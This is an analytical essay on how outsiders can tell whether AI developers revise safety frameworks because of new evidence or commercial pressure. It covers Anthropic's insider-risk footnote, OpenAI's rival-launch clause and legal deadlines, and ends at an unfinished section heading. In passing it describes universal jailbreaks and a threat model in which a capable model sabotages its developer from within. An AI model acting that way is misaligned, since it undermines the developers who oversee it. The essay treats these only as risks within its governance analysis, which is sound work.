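A developer can therefore revise a safety policy because the evidence changed, because its incentives changed, or because its incentives biased the evidence it gathered. OpenAI's safety drills could have lost priority in any of these ways. The drills might have kept finding problems that continuous testing had already caught. Or they might have been as useful as ever, but too slow for the new release schedule. Or OpenAI might have wanted to drop the drills because of the schedule, and so looked for problems that continuous testing catches and drills miss, but never for problems that drills catch and continuous testing misses.

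The routes differ in what would have prevented the revision. If the evidence alone was enough, OpenAI would have given the drills less priority even with an unchanged release schedule. If the payoff alone was enough, it would have done so whatever the drills had found. When the payoff bends the evidence, both are necessary: without the faster schedule nobody would have gone looking for reasons to do without the drills, and without some real findings nobody could have made a respectable case. (In a fourth situation, the evidence and the payoff are each sufficient, and removing either one changes nothing.)

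A revision is hard to classify when commercial incentives skewed how people at the company read the evidence. They did change their beliefs after looking at evidence, but they would have kept the commitment if those incentives had stayed the same. Commercial pressure was therefore one of the causes, and the revision shouldn't count purely as learning.

People can be sincere in all three cases. Employees who follow good evidence are sincere, and so are executives who openly say that a commitment has become too expensive. Employees whose interests have shaped their reading of the evidence also believe what they write, and like the students who thought themselves immune, they may be the last to notice the influence. If every internal message about a revision leaked and matched the published explanation, that would be good evidence that the company hadn't lied, but it wouldn't show whether the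 company would have reached the same conclusion if it had nothing to gain.

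## How capability jumps, rival launches and legal deadlines change evidence and stakes together

Since even a sincere explanation doesn't settle why a company revised its policy, outsiders often look at timing instead. They find out what happened shortly before the revision and infer the reason from that. The inference is weak if the event changed both what the company knew and what it stood to gain or lose. Such an event is a common cause of the new evidence and the new stakes, and it can lead to a revision along two paths:

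- event → evidence → revision
- event → stakes → revision

Each arrow means that one thing helps cause the next. The path through evidence represents learning, and the path through stakes represents commercial pressure. Motivated reasoning adds an arrow from stakes to evidence.

When a company revises its safety policy soon after an event, the event probably contributed. But the timing does little to show whether the event did so by changing the evidence or the stakes, because the same event can change both, and either change may take about as long to lead to a revision.

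### Capability jumps

High scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are evidence that a model is close to a threshold, and they usually also mean that the model is worth more. A model that can plan a long series of laboratory steps and correct its own mistakes could help someone make a weapon, but it could also help a drug company. The same results that oblige a developer to add safeguards therefore make it more expensive to delay release until those safeguards are ready.

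According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model, whether or not it had shown by then that the model needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, so it launched the model under that standard on 22 May 2025 as a precaution.

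Anthropic listed better tool use and better performance on long, multi-step tasks among the signs that Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These are also abilities that business customers pay for.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. In version 2.1 of its policy, effective 31 March, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk", defined as risk from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, now counts as a sophisticated insider, and the standard no longer requires Anthropic to guard against theft by such people.

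Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its version history and explained it in its change log. The danger behind the CBRN-3 threshold is that large numbers of people might use a model without its protections. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past the protections, than through theft of the weights. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk. The security standard also applies at the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches when it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. There, Anthropic said, the main concern is that the model itself might sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

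Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard because it did not meet it. They asked why a company that already met the old standard would change it a week before using it. They also doubted that the change was minor, since Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights", and much of the technical staff might have access to them. Hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own insiders may not be able to stop organised criminals, whom the standard still covered. As for Anthropic's stated reasons, thieves might take a model for its commercial value and spread it widely, and a stolen model that can do AI research could help a less careful developer catch up.

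The launch also drew attention to an older change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on launch day, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had dropped that promise in version 2.1, saying capability thresholds don't come in neat levels. Anthropic replied that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but noted that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning that a model was approaching them. Obsolete later corrected the article, which had understated how openly Anthropic recorded the change, so the "quietly" in its title is only partly fair.

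The controls that Anthropic was building make the new line between basic and sophisticated insiders look less arbitrary. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to replace employees' standing access to the weights with temporary access on request. By May 2025, it had a system that required an employee who needed the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The people who can use this system seem to be much the same people whom version 2.2 calls sophisticated insiders. They still have to go through its controls, so the protection of the weights may not have changed at all on 14 May. Version 2.2 did change how much Anthropic had to demonstrate before declaring the standard met.

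This is compatible with learning, because people who build a security system find out what it can and can't stop. They might have realised, for example, that a rule about "most insider risk" would require them to show that two employees could not conspire to approve each other's requests, and concluded that CBRN-3 did not justify the effort. But they could equally have told management that meeting the old rule would take another three months. Anthropic would then have had to delete the weights of its most valuable model, unless an interim measure such as an isolated network was enough.

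Higher scores on weapons tests can't explain the change by themselves, because they are a reason to protect the weights more. If learning led to version 2.2, Anthropic must have learned something else as the launch approached, either about how attackers would get hold of the model or about what its controls could do. Anthropic's change log contains an argument of this sort but no new finding to support it. Anthropic could have made most of that argument six weeks earlier, when it revised the policy but left the footnote on insiders unchanged. People often examine a rule closely only when they have to apply it, which is also when they first feel the burden of complying, so the delay is only modest evidence of pressure.

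Outsiders could compare the two footnotes, read the company's reasons and see the launch eight days later. They could also see that 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% that Anthropic had forecast. But they couldn't see whether the controls in place on 13 May already met the old footnote, how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, or when the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic could have published the new footnote that week because it had thought harder about theft or because it was running out of time.

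### Rival launches

When a rival releases a strong model, other developers learn that its capabilities are within reach, perhaps sooner than they had expected. If the rival also runs a safeguard at scale without driving users away, they learn that the safeguard is practical. They can also learn from a rival's safety documents. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track.

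As in the pathogen filter example, a rival's model reduces the harm that one company can prevent by holding back, and it also takes customers from a company that does hold back. Both effects are largest when the rival's model is just as good and available to anyone. The safety argument for relaxing a safeguard is therefore strongest when the commercial argument is strongest.

OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 includes a clause for this situation as part of a broader rewrite. OpenAI cut the list of capabilities with binding thresholds to three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, explaining that much of the necessary information is classified and that fissile material is hard to obtain. It also moved some kinds of autonomous behaviour to that list, because it thought its account of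 those dangers wasn't mature enough yet. It removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. The revision also added requirements, including a separate report on whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasoned that this could raise the level of risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. The company may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

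- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release has happened and fits this description.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The conditions rule out some of the worst uses. OpenAI can't relax a safeguard in secret or because of a rumour about a competitor's plans. But the last condition depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard is more protective, and OpenAI is limited almost entirely by its own judgement about overall risk. Relaxing a safeguard also becomes easier to justify as the rival's model spreads, because each further model adds less risk. If five companies each raised the risk by 3% and concluded that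 3% isn't meaningful, together they would raise it by about 16%.

Anthropic had a similar clause at least two weeks earlier. Version 2.1 of its policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's clause can therefore take effect sooner than OpenAI's, and it contains no promise to remain more careful than the rival. It does require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The table of contents of version 3.4, from July 2026, lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic has since given the subject more space.

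Competition was intense when OpenAI wrote its clause. In the framework, OpenAI noted that it was releasing models faster and that more companies were building frontier models. Obsolete collected other signs from the same weeks. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing from months to days. Google DeepMind went for weeks without publishing a safety report on its flagship model. Later that month, an OpenAI employee boasted that the latest update to the company's standard model was the quickest it had ever shipped. A company in that position had good commercial reasons to want such a clause, though none of this shows what OpenAI's leadership had in mind when it approved the clause.

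The same facts support the learning explanation. When there are only two or three careful developers at the frontier, a company can reasonably write its framework without considering what others do. Once there are many, some may release dangerous models without safeguards, and a company that ignores them will misjudge how much good its own safeguards do. An outsider with no stake in OpenAI might well have recommended such a clause, and might have written similar conditions. The conditions also count a little in OpenAI's favour. The company can amend its framework whenever it likes, so it didn't need a clause to lower its safeguards when rivals did, and writing one made some ways of lowering them more embarrassing. But a company that relaxes its safeguards under an existing clause can say it is following its policy, which sounds better than saying it has weakened the policy.

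It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked the clause, though it would have to acknowledge doing so publicly. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which OpenAI described its practices in May 2026, mentions no such adjustment. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has not invoked the clause, because it could have put the acknowledgement in a report on a single model.

OpenAI may also not need the clause. Elsewhere in the 2025 framework, OpenAI told its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's launch could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards for a new model without a change to the text or an announcement.

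If OpenAI invoked the clause, outsiders would see the rival's release, OpenAI's acknowledgement and perhaps some information comparing the two companies' safeguards. They could check whether the rival's model was less protected, but it would be much harder to tell whether OpenAI had acted because its safeguards now prevented less harm or because its customers had begun to leave, since the rival's release would have caused both.

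### Legal deadlines

When a law requires a safety framework, someone at the company has to review the old one line by line before the deadline. The reviewer may find real faults, such as a danger the framework omits or a procedure nobody follows. But because the law penalises broken promises, the reviewer also has a reason to remove promises that look risky. According to the law firm Steptoe, California's attorney general can seek penalties for failing to publish or update a framework, so the company can't ignore the deadline.

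Most of the large developers already had a framework to review, and several new or revised documents appeared close to legal dates:

- 29 September 2025: California's governor signed SB-53, with 1 January 2026 as its starting date, as reported in Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients.
- 19 December 2025: Anthropic announced a separate document for the Californian law in Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).
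- 30 December 2025: xAI (2025) updated its framework, two days before the law took effect.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covering both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.
- 30 June 2026: xAI (2026) issued another version, which uses terms from the EU Code.
- August 2026: the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models was due to begin.

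xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed the opening of its document in telling ways. The previous version, which xAI (2025) had last updated on 20 August, was a "Risk Management Framework" about "significant risks". The December version is a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" about "significant risks, including catastrophic risks", and xAI states near the top that it complies with the Californian law. Much of the rest of the opening, including the promise to keep reviewing the document, is nearly the same in both.

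The deadline clearly determined when xAI published this, but that doesn't tell us whether it also determined what xAI believed. The company might have compared its framework with the law, seen that it had given too little thought to the very worst outcomes, and worked on them before changing the wording. Or its lawyers might have added the law's phrase and left the engineering as it was. In either case, a reader would see the same new wording two days before the deadline. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that found a real fault in October might well save the correction for the version it had to publish in December anyway.

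OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for legal compliance and kept their older frameworks as company policy, which may be the clearest way to serve both purposes. OpenAI explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the "severe harm" that the Preparedness Framework covers. But separate documents also let a company put its minimum obligations in the text written for regulators and its more ambitious promises in a text that it may hope regulators will not enforce. It is harder to tell from the documents why a company divided its commitments than to see how it did so.

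In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Thirteen months later, it included a closely related danger, "harmful manipulation", in its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If new evidence had changed OpenAI's mind, one would expect the company to describe the danger differently. Instead, OpenAI called its approach exploratory and maintained that such risks may be better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by testing models beforehand. That is close to its view in 2025, so the law probably explains the new category. This doesn't show that OpenAI was thinking about fines in particular, since a company that obeys the law on principle would have added the category too.

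OpenAI's process for updating the document is compatible with both explanations. Its legal staff oversee updates and help decide which are necessary, while its safety and security leaders can propose them. OpenAI also promised to assess the whole framework at least once a year, and to consider changes in model capabilities, safeguards and the law. A lawyer who wants to limit the company's liability and a researcher who has found a new danger would use the same procedure, and their changes could appear in the same version.

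Nearness to a legal date is even weaker evidence when a company revises its policy often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so some were bound to fall shortly before August, whatever had prompted them. In version 3.3, issued on 26 May, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and said the new wording would follow the danger more closely. OpenAI announced its rewrite in August itself, but it had just been through the breach at Hugging Face, which is a much more obvious reason to review its rules.

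## Why both explanations predict the same revision

Outsiders who study a revised safety framework often cannot tell whether learning or commercial pressure led to the revision, because either could account for the new text, its date and the company's stated reasons. Explanations that predict the same observations are called observationally equivalent.

If companies that have learned something and companies under commercial pressure delete the same safeguards at the same times and give the same reasons, outsiders can tell no more about the cause from a hundred deletions than from one. They need an observation that is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

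### Two theories of money

Economists encountered this problem long before AI companies wrote safety policies. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) distinguished the pattern in data from the process that generates it, which they called a structure. They defined two structures as observationally equivalent if both generate the same probability distribution for everything the researcher observes. Even unlimited data can reveal only that distribution, not which of two equivalent structures produced it.

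The macroeconomist Thomas Sargent later found a case with large practical consequences. *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent 1975, published in a journal in 1976) compares a theory in which extra money affects output whether or not people expect it with one in which only unexpected changes in money do. Both theories can fit the same history equally well if the central bank has followed a single policy throughout. Some economists, for example in *The Observational Equivalence of Taylor Rule and Taylor-Type Rules*, credit Sargent with coining the term "observational equivalence", although Koopmans and Reiersol had used nearly the same words in 1950.

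A simplified example shows how two different theories can fit equally well. Suppose that money growth each year averages half of the previous year's growth, and that people know this. Money grew by 4% last year, so people expect 2% this year, but it grows by 5%. If output rises by one point for each point of unexpected money growth, it rises by 3 points. Someone who thinks expectations are irrelevant could instead propose that output rises by this year's money growth minus half of last year's, which also gives 5 − 2 = 3. The two formulas agree every year because people always expect half of last year's growth.

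Their predictions differ if the bank changes its policy. Suppose money growth now averages three quarters of the previous year's. After a year of 4%, people expect 3%, so growth of 5% is a surprise of 2 points. The surprise theory predicts that output rises by 2 points, while the other formula still gives 3.

The two theories lead to opposite advice. If money itself matters, the central bank can steady the economy by adjusting the money supply in response to past output. If only surprises matter, no predictable rule works better than another. Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* argued that data from a single policy can never show which advice is right, and described a test that uses a change of policy instead. Sargent and Salih Neftci found that American monetary policy had changed in 1965, then checked which theory's equation had stayed the same across the change. They firmly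 rejected stability for the equation based on money itself (p = 0.002), but narrowly failed to reject it for the equation based on surprises (p = 0.062, where the usual cutoff is 0.05). Sargent called this evidence fragmentary, and it is more useful for illustrating the method than for deciding between the theories.

Beyer and Farmer (2008), in *What We Don't Know about the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, found the same problem in two more recent models. Economists who observe only one policy cannot tell the models apart, yet the models have different implications for what the central bank should do.

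Over the history of safety frameworks, the evidence and the commercial stakes have tended to change together, much as economic variables do under a single monetary policy. While they do, either one can explain the revisions well, so a wrong explanation can have an excellent record. Sargent (2008) makes a related point about economic models, which can match the historical data and still be wrong about events that people have rarely observed. Someone who thinks companies follow the evidence might predict their revisions correctly for years, and then be wrong the first time the evidence calls for a safeguard that has become very expensive.

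### A safeguard that costs $60 million

A small model makes the equivalence easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer keeps a safeguard for another year if

p × e × L ≥ c

where p is the chance that some harm happens during the year without the safeguard, e is the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, L is the loss the developer assigns to the harm, and c is the cost of keeping the safeguard, including lost sales.

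Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance (p) of a $10 billion loss (L), and a safeguard costing $60 million (c) would prevent half of the expected loss (e = 0.5). Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The safeguard reduces this by $100 million, which is more than it costs, so the developer keeps it.

Then a rival launches an equally capable model without the safeguard. As with the pathogen filter, the safeguard may now prevent less harm. If e falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the benefit falls to $40 million and the developer drops the safeguard. This is learning, because the developer has found out that the safeguard does less good.

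The launch may also take customers from the developer. Suppose e stays at 0.5 and lost sales raise c, the cost of keeping the commitment, to $150 million. The benefit is still $100 million, so the developer again drops the safeguard, this time without having learned anything about the harm or the protection.

| What the launch changes | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $60 million | Keep |
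| e falls to 0.2 | $40 million | $60 million | Drop |
| c rises to $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | Drop |
| e falls to 0.2 and c rises to $150 million | $40 million | $150 million | Drop |
| e falls to 0.4 and c rises to $90 million | $80 million | $90 million | Drop |

An outsider can see that the policy has lost a safeguard, but can't see e or c. The company could even truthfully explain all four deletions the same way, by saying that after the rival's launch the safeguard was no longer worth its cost.

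The developer's later decisions may not show which explanation is right either. Suppose the rival adds the same safeguard a year later. People who want to do harm can no longer avoid the developer's safeguard by switching, so e returns to 0.5. Customers can't avoid it either, so c returns to $60 million. The developer restores the safeguard whether it was e or c that had changed in the first place. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the restoration as proof of good faith or the deletion as proof of greed.

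Motivated reasoning can produce the same deletion indirectly. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any value of e between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer has been using 0.5. The cost rises to $90 million, which is still less than the benefit of $100 million, so the rise alone doesn't justify dropping the safeguard. But it gives somebody a reason to ask for a new study of the safeguard, which settles on 0.4. The benefit is now $80 million, below the cost, so the developer drops the safeguard, and the company's file would contain a sincere estimate and a correct calculation.

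The model works the same way for a revision that tightens a policy. Suppose the developer has not adopted an additional safeguard because it would cost $150 million and have a benefit of only $100 million. Tests then show that its new model is more dangerous than it thought, and p doubles to 4%. The benefit rises to $200 million, and the developer adds the safeguard to its framework. Alternatively, p stays at 2%, but a new law makes the developer liable for damage it previously would not have had to pay for, and L doubles to $20 billion. The benefit again rises to $200 million, and the developer adds the same safeguard. Readers who credit the company with taking the danger seriously would be right in the first case but wrong in the second, where the company was responding to the law.

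Even an outsider who knew which of the four quantities had changed might not know whether the change was learning, because they would also need to know why it changed. L can rise because of liability, or because the developer finds out that the harm would injure more people than it had assumed. The same is true of c, as the case of staff time showed.

### Confounding, overdetermination and mixed motives

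People often say revisions are hard to interpret because learning and pressure are "confounded", because companies "have mixed motives", or because a revision "would have happened anyway". These are different problems, and better information helps with some more than others.

Confounding arises when a common cause distorts an estimate. Suppose a researcher uses rival launches as a sign of commercial pressure to measure how strongly that pressure weakens safety policies. She finds that companies weaken a safeguard in 30% of the months with a major rival launch and in 10% of the months without one. If she attributes the whole 20-point difference to pressure, she will probably overestimate its effect, because launches also change the evidence. To correct the estimate, she would need to measure how much each launch changed the evidence and compare launches that changed it equally.

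If she can't measure that, confounding leads to observational equivalence. The 20 points could then come entirely from pressure, entirely from learning or from any mixture of the two, and more months of data would only make the figure of 20 more precise. Koopmans and Reiersol treat confounding in designed experiments as a case of the same problem. An experimenter may choose to give up identifying some complicated effects to measure simpler ones better. Outsiders who study safety frameworks don't have that choice, and the effects they most want to separate are among those that events have mixed together.

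A revision is overdetermined when each cause alone would have been enough. In the model, this happens when e falls to 0.2 and c rises to $150 million. If the rival's launch had left the safeguard as useful as before, the developer would still have dropped it because of the cost, and if the cost had stayed the same, the developer would still have dropped it because it did too little good. Someone with complete access to the company could establish all of this but could not name one cause that made the difference, because removing either one would have left the decision unchanged. The company's claim that it would have made the change on safety grounds alone and a critic's claim that it would have made the change for money can therefore both be true.

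Mixed motives also include cases where neither learning nor pressure would have been enough alone. If e falls only to 0.4 and c rises only to $90 million, the benefit is $80 million. The developer would have kept the safeguard at the old cost of $60 million, and it would have paid the higher cost for the old benefit of $100 million. It drops the safeguard only because both changed, so the revision required both learning and pressure.

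Overdetermination and mixed motives therefore concern what caused a revision inside the company, while observational equivalence means that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. A revision caused only by learning can look the same to them as one caused only by pressure. Concluding from an ambiguous record that "it was probably a bit of both" is a common mistake, because ambiguity is not evidence of a mixture.

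### How much one revision should change anyone's mind

Exact equivalence is rare. More often, an observation is slightly more probable under one explanation than the other, and it helps to be able to say how slightly. The likelihood ratio does this. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. To update a belief, multiply the odds before the observation by this ratio:

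odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer gives learning and pressure even odds. A company then weakens its policy shortly after a rival's launch. The observer thinks this had a probability of 0.7 if learning drives revisions and 0.8 if pressure does. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, so the odds on learning fall from 1 to 0.875. Even if the revision was widely reported, the observer's probability for learning should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

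If the company instead did something with a probability of 0.1 under learning and 0.5 under pressure, the ratio would be 0.2, and the probability of learning would fall from 50% to about 17%. This observation is less probable than the other under both explanations, but it is far more informative. How much an observation supports an explanation depends on how well the rival explanation fits it too.

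Dropping the safeguards that contain a company's own models during testing might be an example of the more informative kind. A rival's launch doesn't make containment less useful, so it is a poor safety reason to drop them, but it could be a commercial reason if containment slows research. The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 are guesses, but the gap between them is based on how the safeguard works.

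Weak evidence also does little to change the minds of people who disagree. After the ordinary weakening, someone who was 80% confident in the learning explanation would drop to 78%, and someone who was 20% confident would drop to 18%. Both can find the same revision just as they expected and feel confirmed. This may be why arguments about particular revisions rarely persuade anybody.

In principle, about twelve independent observations with a ratio of 0.875 would together be as informative as a single one with a ratio of 0.2. But Anthropic's policy had fewer than twelve versions up to July 2026, and they aren't independent observations, since the same company wrote them under similar conditions. A ratio this close to 1 is also sensitive to small errors. If the observer had mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, using 0.8 for learning and 0.7 for pressure, the same revision would have raised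 the probability of learning to 53%, and the error would repeat with each further revision. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 0.1, so the combined result of many weak observations would mostly reflect the observer's assumptions.

Even striking timing is usually weak evidence for one explanation over the other. If revisions had nothing to do with rival launches, the chance that a company would weaken its policy in the month after a launch might be only 0.1. The probabilities under the two explanations, 0.7 and 0.8, are both much higher, so the timing is good evidence that the launch had something to do with the revision. But they are close to each other, so the timing is much weaker evidence of whether the launch led to the revision by changing the evidence or the stakes.

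The direction of a single revision is often weak evidence for either explanation, for a similar reason. A rival's launch tends to lower e and raise c, which both favour weakening the policy. A serious incident tends to raise p, because it shows that the danger is real, and L, because regulators and customers are watching. These changes favour tightening the policy. Anyone who knows what kind of event preceded the revision can therefore often guess its direction without knowing which explanation is right.

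The company's stated reason is even weaker evidence, since companies usually say they have learned something. If the probability of saying so is 0.95 under learning and 0.9 under pressure, the statement raises the probability of learning from 50% to about 51%. Naming a particular finding that others could check would be more informative, because a company without one would be less likely to do so.

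One precaution is to write down how probable each explanation makes the possible revisions before reading the actual one, because either explanation is easy to adjust afterwards. If a company weakens a safeguard, an observer can say it learned that the safeguard was ineffective, and if it strengthens the safeguard, that it learned the danger was greater. If "learning" covers every possible revision, it can't make any particular one very probable, so an observer who assigns the revision a probability of 0.7 under "learning" after reading it has set the figure too high. The same applies to "pressure" if its meaning shifts from cutting costs to pleasing regulators.

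### Governments that seem to copy one another

Political scientists have a similar problem with governments. When one American state after another adopts a policy, the states may be learning from each other, but they may also be competing for taxpayers and industry, or trying to resemble a neighbour they admire. Gilardi (2010) writes that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to distinguish convincingly between learning, competition and emulation.

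Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, showed that the appearance of influence can be misleading. In their model, governments choose between policies over two periods. Everyone knows each policy's ideological position, but nobody knows at first how well a new policy will work. A government that tries it finds out and can use what it learned in the second period. In one version of the model, governments learn only from their own experience. In the other, they also learn from one another's experiments, so a government may wait and let another take the risk.

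The two variants produce many of the same patterns. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (McCann, 2014) lists several. Some states adopt policies earlier than others, and neighbouring or similar states adopt in clusters. Adoptions can also start slowly, speed up and then level off in an S-shaped curve. Researchers had often taken such patterns as evidence that policies spread from state to state.

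These patterns also appear among states that ignore each other, because similar states face similar pressures. Two farming states with the same industries and the same kind of voters tend to find the same policy attractive. If a crisis draws attention to a problem, both may act within a year or two. States with internal reasons to act sooner, such as a strong interest group, become the leaders. On a map, the policy seems to spread from one state to the next, even though no government considered what the others were doing.

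Volden and colleagues conclude that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Governments may still learn from one another, but to test for this, researchers should look for behaviour that is likely only if they do. Clusters of adoptions are mostly irrelevant to that test. McCann uses the model to predict several such behaviours. For example, states should be more likely to adopt a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere, and ideologically moderate states should respond to that success more than extreme ones.

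*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) tested how easily a standard statistical method goes wrong. Adam simulated 49 states on a square grid, each choosing at ten points in time between its existing policy and a better one. In some runs the states learned only from their own results, and in others they relied mainly on their neighbours'. He then used a regression to test whether a state was more likely to have the better policy when its neighbours had it.

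The regression gave the right answer when states could see exactly how well a policy worked, but when their information was noisy, it indicated diffusion among states that were independent. Noise sometimes made a state underestimate its existing policy and try the other one sooner, so many states adopted the better policy within a short time. Once most squares on a small grid have changed colour, some will inevitably form clusters.

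Adam also found that the two kinds of state differed in how often they reversed a decision. With noisy information, independent states changed policy twice in only 4 of 4,900 cases. States that watched their neighbours changed two or three times in about 63% of cases, because each neighbour's experiment gave them another reason to reconsider. The size of this gap depends on the simulation's design, which made the second group react strongly to their neighbours' experience. A broader and more reliable conclusion is that a pattern researchers had hardly looked at distinguished the two groups when the most visible one could not.

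These models don't apply directly to AI companies. Both variants of the model by Volden and colleagues involve learning, and differ only in whose experience the government learns from. Reversals, which were informative in the simulation, would do little to distinguish learning from commercial pressure, because a company's commercial position can change back and forth as quickly as its evidence. But the warning about clusters still applies. Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses about less careful rivals in their frameworks by mid-April 2025. This doesn't show that one copied the other, or that each gave the other permission, because both faced the same crowded market and could equally have written the clauses independently.

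A closer parallel comes from research on regulators. When a regulator's decisions favour large companies, critics tend to suspect capture, meaning that the regulator serves the companies' interests instead of the public's. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a drug regulator that learns about products over time and is subject to political pressure, but is not captured by producers. In the model, firms that submit more applications may still be more likely to win approval, and win it faster, so the pattern that capture would produce can arise without it. Similarly, commercial pressure predicts that a revised safety policy will benefit the company, but critics who point to that benefit have not yet shown that learning would predict a different revision.

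### Whether better data would solve the problem

A good objection is that the two explanations look equivalent only because outsiders see little more than a date and a changed paragraph, which almost any two explanations would fit. Inside the company, people who had learned something would have test results to discuss, while people under pressure would have sales forecasts. On this view, the equivalence is temporary and has more to do with corporate secrecy than with the explanations themselves.

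The objection is right about the definition. Koopmans and Reiersol defined equivalence in terms of the variables the researcher observes, so two structures can be equivalent for one researcher and easy to tell apart for another who observes more. In the model of the $60 million safeguard, anyone who could see that e had fallen while c had stayed the same could easily tell that deletion from one in which only c had risen.

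A political science study of cuts in unemployment benefits shows how more detailed data can help. According to McCann, Gilardi examined whether governments made cuts after others had, and also which consequences of the earlier cuts they responded to. Right-wing governments responded more to the effects on elections, and left-wing governments more to the effects on unemployment. Two governments that made the same cut could therefore have been responding to different consequences, which a list of adoptions would not show.

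But finer data help only if the process that produced them left a distinguishing trace, as Koopmans and Reiersol show with an example. A researcher wants to know the slope of a straight line that relates two quantities, but can measure both only with error. If the quantities and the errors all follow the normal bell curve, two averages, two variances and a covariance describe the data completely, and every possible slope is compatible with those five numbers. If the errors are normal but the underlying quantities are not, the slope also affects other features of the data, such as how lopsided they are, and the researcher can recover it by examining those features.

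Some revisions will have left such traces and others won't. The hardest cases are those where someone with a stake in the outcome produced the finer data. Suppose the company's file shows that it estimated e at 0.4 before it dropped the safeguard. That rules out the possibility that the company ignored the evidence and looked only at its sales, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. The question is now why the company chose 0.4, instead of why it dropped the safeguard. This is progress, because other experts can check an estimate more easily than a motive, but the two explanations may still fit the more detailed evidence equally well.

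When data can't settle a question, an assumption used in their place can determine the answer. Sargent describes how this went wrong in an early test of the theories about inflation and unemployment. Robert Solow and James Tobin wanted to know whether expected inflation affects unemployment, but they couldn't observe what people expected, so they assumed that people form expectations by averaging past inflation rates with weights that add up to one. Sargent pointed out that if each year's inflation had tended to be only 0.3 times the previous year's, sensible people would have used a weight of 0.3. Because of the assumption about the weights, the test would then have shown that expected inflation affects unemployment even if it had no effect.

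Outsiders can easily make a similar mistake with safety frameworks. They might assume, for example, that a company that had really learned something would publish its test results, so a revision without results must be due to pressure. But a company may have good reasons to keep the results of weapons tests secret, and it would be least willing to publish the most alarming ones. Koopmans and Reiersol thought scientific honesty requires researchers to choose assumptions based on what they know about the subject, not because the assumptions would give them an answer. Outsiders can learn something from missing results only if they know how the company handles sensitive ones, and otherwise they are just assuming that missing results mean pressure.

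## Anthropic's February 2026 revision read both ways

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and explained the revision at unusual length. The company gave its reasons in a post. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the drafting, gave his own in much more detail, and several employees argued with critics in public. If readers can ever use published reasons to tell learning from commercial pressure, they should be able to do so here.

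### What version 3.0 changed

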